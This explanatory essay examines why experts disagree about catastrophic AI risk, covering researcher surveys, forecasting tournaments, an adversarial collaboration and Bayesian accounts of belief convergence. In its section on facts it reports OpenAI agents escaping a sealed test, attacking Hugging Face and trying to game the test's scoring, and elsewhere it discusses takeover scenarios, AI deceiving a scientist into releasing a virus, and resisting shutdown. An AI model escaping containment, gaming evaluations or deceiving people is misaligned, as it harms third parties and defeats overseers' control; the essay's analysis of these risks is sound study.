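# Why disagreement about catastrophic AI risk persists when the evidence is shared

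## Who disagrees about catastrophic AI risk, and by how much?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse. The most extreme case is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. AI developers have argued about this danger for decades, mostly among themselves. The argument reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing to build systems they cannot control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

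Most of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk is public. Companies publish test results for their models, outside investigators write up accidents, and anyone can read the main arguments for and against alarm. Yet the people who know this material best give probabilities of catastrophe that range from far below 1% to well above 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists some of their estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton's estimate is 10–20%, Bengio's is 20% and LeCun's is below 0.01%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned of the danger, is above 95%. The exact values deserve little weight, because the list relies on Wikipedia and on PauseAI, a campaign group, and the people on it did not all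 have the same outcome in mind. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap between LeCun and Hinton. The two sides have debated at length, and in 2023 some of them worked together to find out what divides them, but most of the disagreement remains.

A probability estimate for AI catastrophe expresses how strongly someone believes it will happen, and is not based on a record of past AI catastrophes. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing a given piece of evidence. Two people with very different priors can see the same evidence and still be far apart. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's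 view of the main question. One person's crux might be whether AI can learn to do AI research without human help, while another's might be whether a computer program could ever get a lethal virus made.

People described as "concerned" put the chance of catastrophe high, often above 10%, while "skeptics" put it low, often below 1%. The word "skeptic" can mislead, because many skeptics call the risk serious. They have reason to, since a 0.5% chance of losing all 8.3 billion people alive means about 41 million expected deaths.

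How large the disagreement looks depends on how it is measured. If a skeptic puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned researcher puts it at 20%, their estimates are about 20 percentage points apart, and the researcher's is 200 times as high. In odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), the factor is about 250. If the researcher lowers her estimate to 10%, the gap in percentage points halves, which looks like substantial convergence, but her estimate is still 100 times the skeptic's.

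### The surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are a better guide to the spread of opinion than lists of famous names, which over-represent people with something striking to say. In the best-known series, a small research group surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the group's methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 round, for which the group wrote to some 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues and received 2,778 replies.

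One question in that round was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or an equally severe and lasting loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reexamined the 1,321 individual answers and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, so a headline about "the 5% that experts expect" would misstate the views of a great many of them.

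AI Impacts collected the next round of answers in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the main figures. The median on the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubling of the median probably overstates the change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, so a modest shift can move the middle respondent from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose by only two points. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026.

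These numbers may be high because worried people were more likely to reply. Response rates were low (15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024), and the 2023 survey drew several critical responses, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts has a fairly good answer to this concern. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. More tellingly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so the median is hard to attribute to committed worriers. This doesn't show that the guesses are accurate, and AI Impacts itself treats them as rough estimates. The 2024 sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they publish less and less at the venues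 from which AI Impacts draws its names.

Other groups differ as widely. In a long-run forecasting tournament, the estimates of domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) differed by roughly a factor of ten. Language models agree more closely. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 of them, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. The models are probably repeating what people have written, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Someone who asks a chatbot for the odds may therefore wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

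### How wording and definitions move the number

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. AI Impacts can measure part of this effect because it randomly assigns different versions of a question. In 2023, the median answer to one version of the extinction question was 10%, while the others had a median of 5%. Wording affects estimates of timing far more. In the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the question of when every occupation could be automated, the equivalent year was 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

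A survey at Harvard illustrates how estimates of AI risk can depend on the sample, the question and the answer options. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the 2023 question for the audience of a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Afterwards, the median was in the 60–80% range. People who chose to attend a talk on that book were not a random sample. The question was also different, because attendees had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which ruled out government intervention. They chose from seven ranges, five of them above 20%. The lowest covered everything under 5%, so the survey could not distinguish someone who put the risk at 4% from someone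 who put it at one in a million, which is the kind of disagreement that matters most here.

The definition of the outcome can affect estimates even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before answering again. Its 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" within five years from 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered. The study's examples of catastrophic harm include more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. So although these estimates sound far more alarming than the AI Impacts figures, a person could accept all of them and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

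Time limits matter in the same way. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" covers a single decade, whereas the general AI Impacts question has no end date, so he is much more worried than a researcher who answers that question with 10%. His estimate also concerns future systems. He considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and plenty of skeptics would agree.

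Even the 1,321 researchers who all read the same question in 2023 disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of their answers ranging from 0% to 70%. A little of that spread may come from different interpretations of the question, since one reader might take "disempowerment" to include a slow, peaceful handover of decisions to machines and another might think only of a violent takeover. Such differences seem unlikely to explain most of the spread.

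### Facts, probabilities, values and policy

People who argue about AI risk are often arguing about four different things at once, and it helps to take them apart.

Disagreements about facts concern what has happened or what a system can do, and investigation can often settle them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a sealed cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to game it. People can accept an account like this and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

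Such facts can make a future catastrophe more or less likely, but they can't settle whether it will happen. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, and finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking one of them into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the attempt would more likely fail because so many steps have to go right in the right order. The two could agree on all the facts and still disagree about the odds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a smaller disagreement, among panelists forecasting when governments would begin to restrict the release of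 powerful models. Anthropic had voluntarily held back its model Mythos. Forecasters who expected early restrictions took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected late ones argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves.

People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still disagree about how much it should count, because their values differ. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will find a 1% chance of extinction intolerable, while someone else may accept that estimate and still think that people whom AI harms today have the stronger claim. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since a person can put the risk at 10%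 and still worry more about something else. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI-made false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, while only 46% thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals.

Views on policy don't follow directly from estimates of the risk. The same researchers, whose median estimate was 10%, split almost evenly over the pace of AI development they would feel best about for the next five years: 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, a figure he finds absurdly high, and stays in his job because he believes his work lowers it. People can also agree on a priority without agreeing on a probability. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed in 2023,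 ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability and commits nobody to any particular measure.

### The camps in the public debate

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* sorts the participants in the disputes of autumn 2026 into seven factions. Only some of these factions differ mainly over the probability of catastrophe.

The "safetyists", such as Hinton and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, fear that humans will lose control of very capable systems. The effective altruists are close to them; their movement began with a focus on global poverty and now pays for much of the research on AI safety. The effective accelerationists, by contrast, expect enormous benefits from fast development and think the fears are overblown. The "tech right", which includes the investor Marc Andreessen and the former White House adviser David Sacks,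 shares that outlook and adds that the United States must stay ahead of China. People who see AI as a "normal technology" consider it powerful but reject both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts.

The size of the extinction risk matters little to the other two camps. AI ethicists such as Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, want people to focus on present harms like biased systems and mass surveillance, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The populist right around Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, objects to job losses and to the political power of technology companies. In September Bannon joined Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, in calling for tight limits on AI, though Sanders wants a treaty with China and Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI.

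A person's camp and conduct are both poor guides to the probability they assign to catastrophe. Elon Musk has long put the odds of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20%, yet he runs an AI company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed the 2023 statement, had softened his position by mid-2025, and in September 2026 agreed that development should slow down. Both appear in The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, which sorts executives and politicians by what they want done. Policy positions are easier to observe than probabilities, but a person who opposes regulation may think the danger is small, think regulation is useless, or worry more about a rival.

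### Why the gap matters for cooperation

This uncertainty about motives becomes a practical problem when safety depends on several states or firms. Suppose a costly precaution would halve the risk of catastrophe. A government that puts the risk at 10% would expect the precaution to reduce it by 5 percentage points. A government that puts it at 0.1% would expect a reduction of only 0.05 points, a hundredth of the benefit for the same cost, and may reasonably decline to pay. If others pay anyway, it free-rides on the safety they provide, though nobody has acted in bad faith. Even a worried government has some temptation to free-ride, because it bears the whole cost of its own precautions and shares the benefit with everyone, but a low estimate makes the temptation much stronger. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, has dismissed fears of AI wiping out humanity and has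 warned against hasty rules that could give China an edge. If he sincerely believes those fears are unfounded, his warning follows easily enough. But the Chinese government or a rival company would find it hard to tell whether a low estimate was sincere or just convenient.

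## What happened when skeptics and concerned experts argued it out?

People may sincerely hold a low or high estimate of catastrophic risk because they have never heard the best case for the opposite view. If this were the main reason skeptics and concerned experts disagree, a long, well-run argument between them should narrow the gap in their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, has organized two such arguments, and the gap remained after both.

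### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions within their own group. They later joined teams that mixed the two groups, and finally saw another team's reasoning before finalizing their forecasts.

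According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organizers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. Predicting other people's answers served as a substitute test because nobody will know for decades whether a forecast for 2100 was right. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* explains that the organizers wanted to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, not just persuasive ones.

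The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the two groups differed most on AI.

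Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger et al. (2023) write in *Forecasting existential risks* that participants exchanged millions of words, and treat the lack of convergence as the most puzzling scientific question from the tournament. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. This may have been easier on long-range questions, where nobody had to fear an embarrassing result any time soon. In support, they point out that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts.

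The contrast between short-run and long-run forecasts is weak support, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimate is harder to explain away, and it looks like the mistake of people who mostly talk to others who agree with them. But it concerns only the worried side, and the superforecasters changed their forecasts just as little. Neither group can win the argument by pointing to its record, because the two were about equally accurate on the short-run questions that have since been resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

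Some participants blamed the quality of the discussion. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant, whose teammates were a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came. Another had wanted video calls, and doubted that a comment thread had ever changed their mind about anything. A third commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so many of the people who might have made the case for concern left early. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and thought that 59 questions were too many to argue about properly. Scott Alexander, whose Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* quotes McCluskey's account at length, suspected that many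 participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and had too little time to absorb them.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The institute designed its next project, an adversarial collaboration, partly to test these complaints. In this kind of study, people who disagree first settle what would count as evidence and then run the study together. This one took place in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI, and involved eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants.

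The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%, and the organizers picked people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. For the other group, the organizers wanted people who were likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with names from the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject.

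Before the debate began, the organizers asked the skeptics to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, along with other material on AI risk. Most of the argument then took place on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long, one-on-one video call with someone from the other side. Each person had to summarize the other's view, and then the two looked for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. Most of the skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

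The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant that either humanity went extinct, or a collapse began before 2100 and kept yearly world output below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99% of people would not count if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilization over a few thousand years.

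| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics, before | Skeptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. The odds implied by the concerned group's median fell from roughly 330 times those implied by the skeptics' median to roughly 210 times. Each median changed by a fifth of its own size, so almost all of the movement in percentage points came from the concerned group, whose median was much higher. It isn't clear that the skeptics as a group became more worried, because their median rose slightly while their mean fell. Five of them raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one raised a forecast only to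 correct a typing error.

Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs, but most of this movement probably had little to do with the skeptics. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six credited this reaction. One of them halved a 60% estimate, partly because public opinion had shifted, culminating in "a public statement by most of the leading figures" (probably the Center for AI Safety's statement, published that May). Another had been thinking harder about regulation and now expected the EU and the US to adopt rules that would help. A skeptic could have prompted this thinking, though the participant didn't say so.

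Of the remaining three, one gave no reason, and one had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that falls short of it, which hardly suggests less worry about AI. Only the third cited something that sounds like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species went extinct after humans arrived. There was also no comparison group of similar people who followed the news for two months without arguing about it, so the five-point fall might have happened anyway.

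The strict definition of existential catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned median was 32% and the skeptics' median was 1%. Converted to odds, the concerned median was about 47 times the skeptics'. That ratio is much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points is wider. The search for cruxes also turned up no near-term question whose answer would close much of the gap, and participants often traced their disagreement to broader assumptions about how the world changes.

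### Could each side state the other's case?

People can argue for 80 hours without making progress if they talk past each other. To check whether this had happened, the organizers asked participants in a final survey for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared how each side described its own arguments with how its opponents described them.

Each group's summary of the other side's case mostly matched the case that side made for itself. The skeptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many things to go wrong in a short time, that killing every person is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group's summaries of the skeptics' case included all of these points. When setting out the case for concern, both groups mentioned how fast AI had been improving, the pressure on developers to be incautious, and the difficulty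 of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Both also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from being switched off. One skeptic, when presenting the case for concern, even complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The concerned group's list of its own arguments begins with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that this claim is missing from the skeptics' version of the list. The skeptics' favorite argument is the reverse, that catastrophe requires many things to go wrong. If disaster requires five independent steps that each have an even chance of happening, the risk is about 3%, but if safety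 requires those five steps, the risk is about 97%. A skeptic who understood all the concerned group's other arguments but missed this one would still not understand a large part of where the group's estimates come from.

The concerned group said little about the skeptics' view that 2100 may be too soon for AI that dangerous. The skeptics credited the concerned group with an argument it rarely made, that so large a danger calls for caution even if it is improbable. A person can fully accept that argument without raising their estimate of the danger's probability.

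In a survey, seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with how well the concerned group understood their arguments. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics' understanding, and three were not. Some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them or had its facts wrong, but the survey makes it unlikely that the two sides simply hadn't grasped what the debate was about. A stricter test would have asked judges to pick out the imitations from a mixture of real and imitated arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarize an argument, and that it may take longer to reach.

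### How much weight can the 2023 result bear?

The 22 participants were too few to represent everyone with an opinion about AI risk, and the organizers chose them because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The way the organizers recruited the skeptics probably also made them less likely to change their forecasts. All eleven had been through months of argument in the tournament and still had forecasts below 1%, so the project in effect selected people whom the case for concern had already failed to persuade. Forecasters new to the subject might have changed their forecasts more.

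Open Philanthropy's role is a reason to worry about bias, since it funded the project and spends heavily on reducing AI risk. Its staff suggested some of the concerned participants and some of the skeptics' reading, and one expert session was with someone from the foundation. But nearly all of this help went to the case for concern, and the skeptics still barely changed their views. The foundation's involvement also answers one of the complaints about the tournament, because this time the concerned side had advocates whom its own community considered good.

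The referrals create a different problem, because people known in a community as good advocates of a position are likely to be committed to it, and some will have built careers on it. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute summary argued that AI safety researchers are more tempted to hold on to their beliefs than superforecasters are. If the researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The commenter took the failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records as strong evidence against the case for concern. That seems too strong, because most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions about geopolitics that resolve within two years, and it isn't clear how far this skill extends to a new technology over eight decades. Skeptics may also be attached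 to the methods that earned them their reputation.

The skeptics spent a great deal of time on the project and had additional reading and expert sessions, so it is hard to argue that they stayed skeptical because nobody had properly explained the danger. It is less clear that the concerned group had enough exposure to the skeptical case, because its 31 hours over eight weeks had to cover forecasts and forum posts as well as calls. With 80 hours and a reading list of the best skeptical work, the group might have lowered its risk estimates further.

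Small movements are common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects too. Of the scholars who described their experiences for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". Some in this last group said they had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. They could learn this because they had run new studies together. The participants in the AI project produced forecasts and arguments, but no new data about AI. Their experience is good evidence that reviewing the same material more carefully doesn't bring people's views closer, but much weaker evidence about how they would respond to new findings.

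### A talk that did change minds

Views did change at the Harvard talk in March 2026 where Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience. Soares spent about 13 minutes explaining why he thinks sufficiently advanced AI would threaten human survival. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing are better placed to understand human values. Audience members then asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed the survey both before and after the talk.

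The average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. (These figures are approximate because Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each answer range.) But 61% of the audience stayed in the same range, while 29 people moved up and six moved down. Newcomers changed most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% moved up, nobody moved down, and the average estimate rose by 12 percentage points. Among those who had heard a great deal, 22% moved up and the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

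This pattern fits what happened in the two forecasting projects. Arguments have the most effect on people who haven't heard them before, and many people in the tournament and the collaboration had. The experts at Harvard still had room to become more worried, since people with different levels of familiarity started out with similar estimates. But ten people is a very small sample, and they rated their own expertise. They also did so after the talk, which could have affected how much they felt they had known beforehand.

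There are good reasons to be cautious about the shift among the newcomers. Like the rest of the audience, they had chosen to attend, and after an hour with a persuasive speaker some may have felt pressure to report more worry, even in an anonymous poll. Nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond that evening. Soares also wrote the paper with Kestin, so he helped study the effect of his own talk. Not all the results flatter him, though, and he and Kestin draw attention to the experts who moved the other way.

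The audience was already far more worried than most AI researchers, and the talk widened that gap. Newcomers' self-reported confidence also rose more than any other group's. A 13-minute talk by a skeptic might have moved a similar audience in the opposite direction, and after both talks the two audiences could be further apart than they began.

### Common ground without a shared estimate

In 2025, two groups of authors tried the more modest task of finding what they already agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world at roughly the pace of electricity or the internet. Both appeared in April 2025, and the two groups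 then debated several times in public.

That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop with Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies AI security. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides agreed on, and they all revised it until they were satisfied with it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists eleven points of agreement.

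The two sides shared several forecasts. They thought AI systems might soon outscore human experts on most existing tests, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected AI to remain a fairly normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if such systems arrived within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

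The authors agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centers, and that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits. They also agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid progress in secret, and that governments should watch for this.

They remained far apart on whether strong AGI is coming soon. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They believe strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace, so they don't expect a company to produce it in the lab just by building larger models. For the same reason, they could easily accept the shared point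 about strong AGI arriving within a decade, since they would take its arrival as a sign that their own view had failed. The two sides also disagreed about how much depends on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect to rely heavily on other ways of controlling AI, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

The joint text contains no probabilities of catastrophe, and it isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side calls its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and so overcome the limits they describe. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to see the difficulty in much the same way. Their own guide to the debate on AI as Normal Technology has a section headed "It is hard to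 understand one worldview when you're committed to another". Even so, people who expect very different things of the 2030s agreed on the same audits, disclosure rules and limits on what AI may control, without settling how likely a catastrophe is. By November 2025 they were working together on measurements that might reveal, early enough to matter, which of the two futures is coming.

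## When should shared evidence bring beliefs together?

New measurements can settle Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with *AI 2027* only if people who start with very different beliefs end up with similar ones after seeing the same results. Mathematicians and economists have studied when this should happen, mostly using Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person changes a probability in response to evidence.

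### The same evidence from two starting points

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A person's prior odds are their prior written as odds, and their posterior odds are their odds after accounting for the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

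In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics' median starting probability of an AI catastrophe was 0.1%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Suppose a skeptic and a concerned person with those probabilities see some alarming evidence, and both agree that it is ten times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. The skeptic's odds go from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. The concerned person's odds go from 1:3 to 10:3, a probability of about 77%. They interpret the evidence the same way, but the gap between their probabilities grows from 25 percentage points to 76. The ratio of their odds stays at 333 because both multiplied their odds by ten.

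More evidence of the same strength has the following effect, as long as each piece is independent of the others:

| Pieces of evidence | Skeptic | Concerned person | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 25 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 76 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 50 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.997% | 1 |

The ratio of their odds is 333 in every row. The gap in percentage points eventually closes because the concerned person's probability can rise little further as it nears 100%, while the skeptic's can still rise a lot. Someone who checked after two pieces of evidence would find them 88 points apart and might well accuse the skeptic of ignoring the evidence.

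Reassuring evidence narrows the gap right away. If both people see something ten times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, the concerned person drops from 25% to about 3% and the skeptic from 0.1% to 0.01%. The gap shrinks to 3 points, but the ratio of their odds is still 333, so by that measure they disagree about as much as before. In the 2023 collaboration, the ratio between the two medians fell. It would have stayed the same if all the participants had applied the same likelihood ratio to what they learned in those eight weeks, so they must have learned somewhat different things or interpreted the same things differently.

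How much a second report should change someone's beliefs depends heavily on whether it is independent of the first. METR and Redwood Research both investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Because both accounts describe the same event, someone who has read one will learn much less from the other. A concerned person who counts ten accounts of one accident as ten pieces of evidence will become far too confident. A skeptic can make the opposite mistake by treating ten separate accidents as one.

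### Watching the same data for long enough

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that when two people start with different priors and watch the same endless stream of data, their forecasts of everything still to come will grow as close as you like. This holds provided that neither person rules out anything the other thinks possible, as QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, says more casually that the people must be rational and "not too opinionated".

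QuantEcon illustrates merging with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One observer starts out expecting heads on 11% of flips and the other on 89%. The difference between their forecasts for the next flip is 78 percentage points at first, about 6 points after 100 flips and about 1 point after 600. They take longer to agree about the more distant future. After 600 flips, there is still some statement about the rest of the sequence on which they differ by 23 points. (Strictly speaking, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers a coin whose bias is drawn at random from one observer's prior. For a coin with a fixed bias, a different theorem gives the same result.)

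The condition about not ruling things out is easy to break. If one person is certain that a coin is fair and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, their beliefs will never get closer, because neither allows for the possibility of being wrong. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that a theory of learning needs real restrictions on people's initial beliefs, ideally based on experiments.

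Most skeptics about AI risk give it a probability above zero, so evidence can still move them. Even the participant in the 2023 collaboration who started at one in a billion should reach 50% after nine independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of ten. Some researchers in the AI Impacts surveys answered 0%. They were probably rounding, but if they meant it literally, no evidence could move them, since zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

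The bigger problem for AI risk is that the data doesn't include the outcome people want to predict. Observers can watch thousands of flips of a coin before predicting the next one, but human extinction would happen at most once, and nobody would be left to update on it. Other data, such as test scores and accidents, is plentiful, and Blackwell and Dubins give some reason to expect people to agree eventually about what the next tests will show. But two people can agree about every future test score and still disagree about where AI is heading. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with *AI 2027* is roughly of this kind.

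### Telling each other what you think

People may also disagree because each knows something the other doesn't. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that even with different information, two people who start with the same prior must agree on an event's probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

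Suppose Anna and Ben share the prior that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each flips the coin once in private. Anna gets heads and now thinks the next flip has a two-thirds chance of being heads, while Ben gets tails and thinks the chance is one third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. This is the simplest of Aumann's examples. In a harder one, neither knows how many flips the other has made. Ben can't tell whether Anna's two thirds comes from a single head or from three heads and a tail, so he doesn't know how much weight to give it. They may need to announce new numbers several times before they agree.

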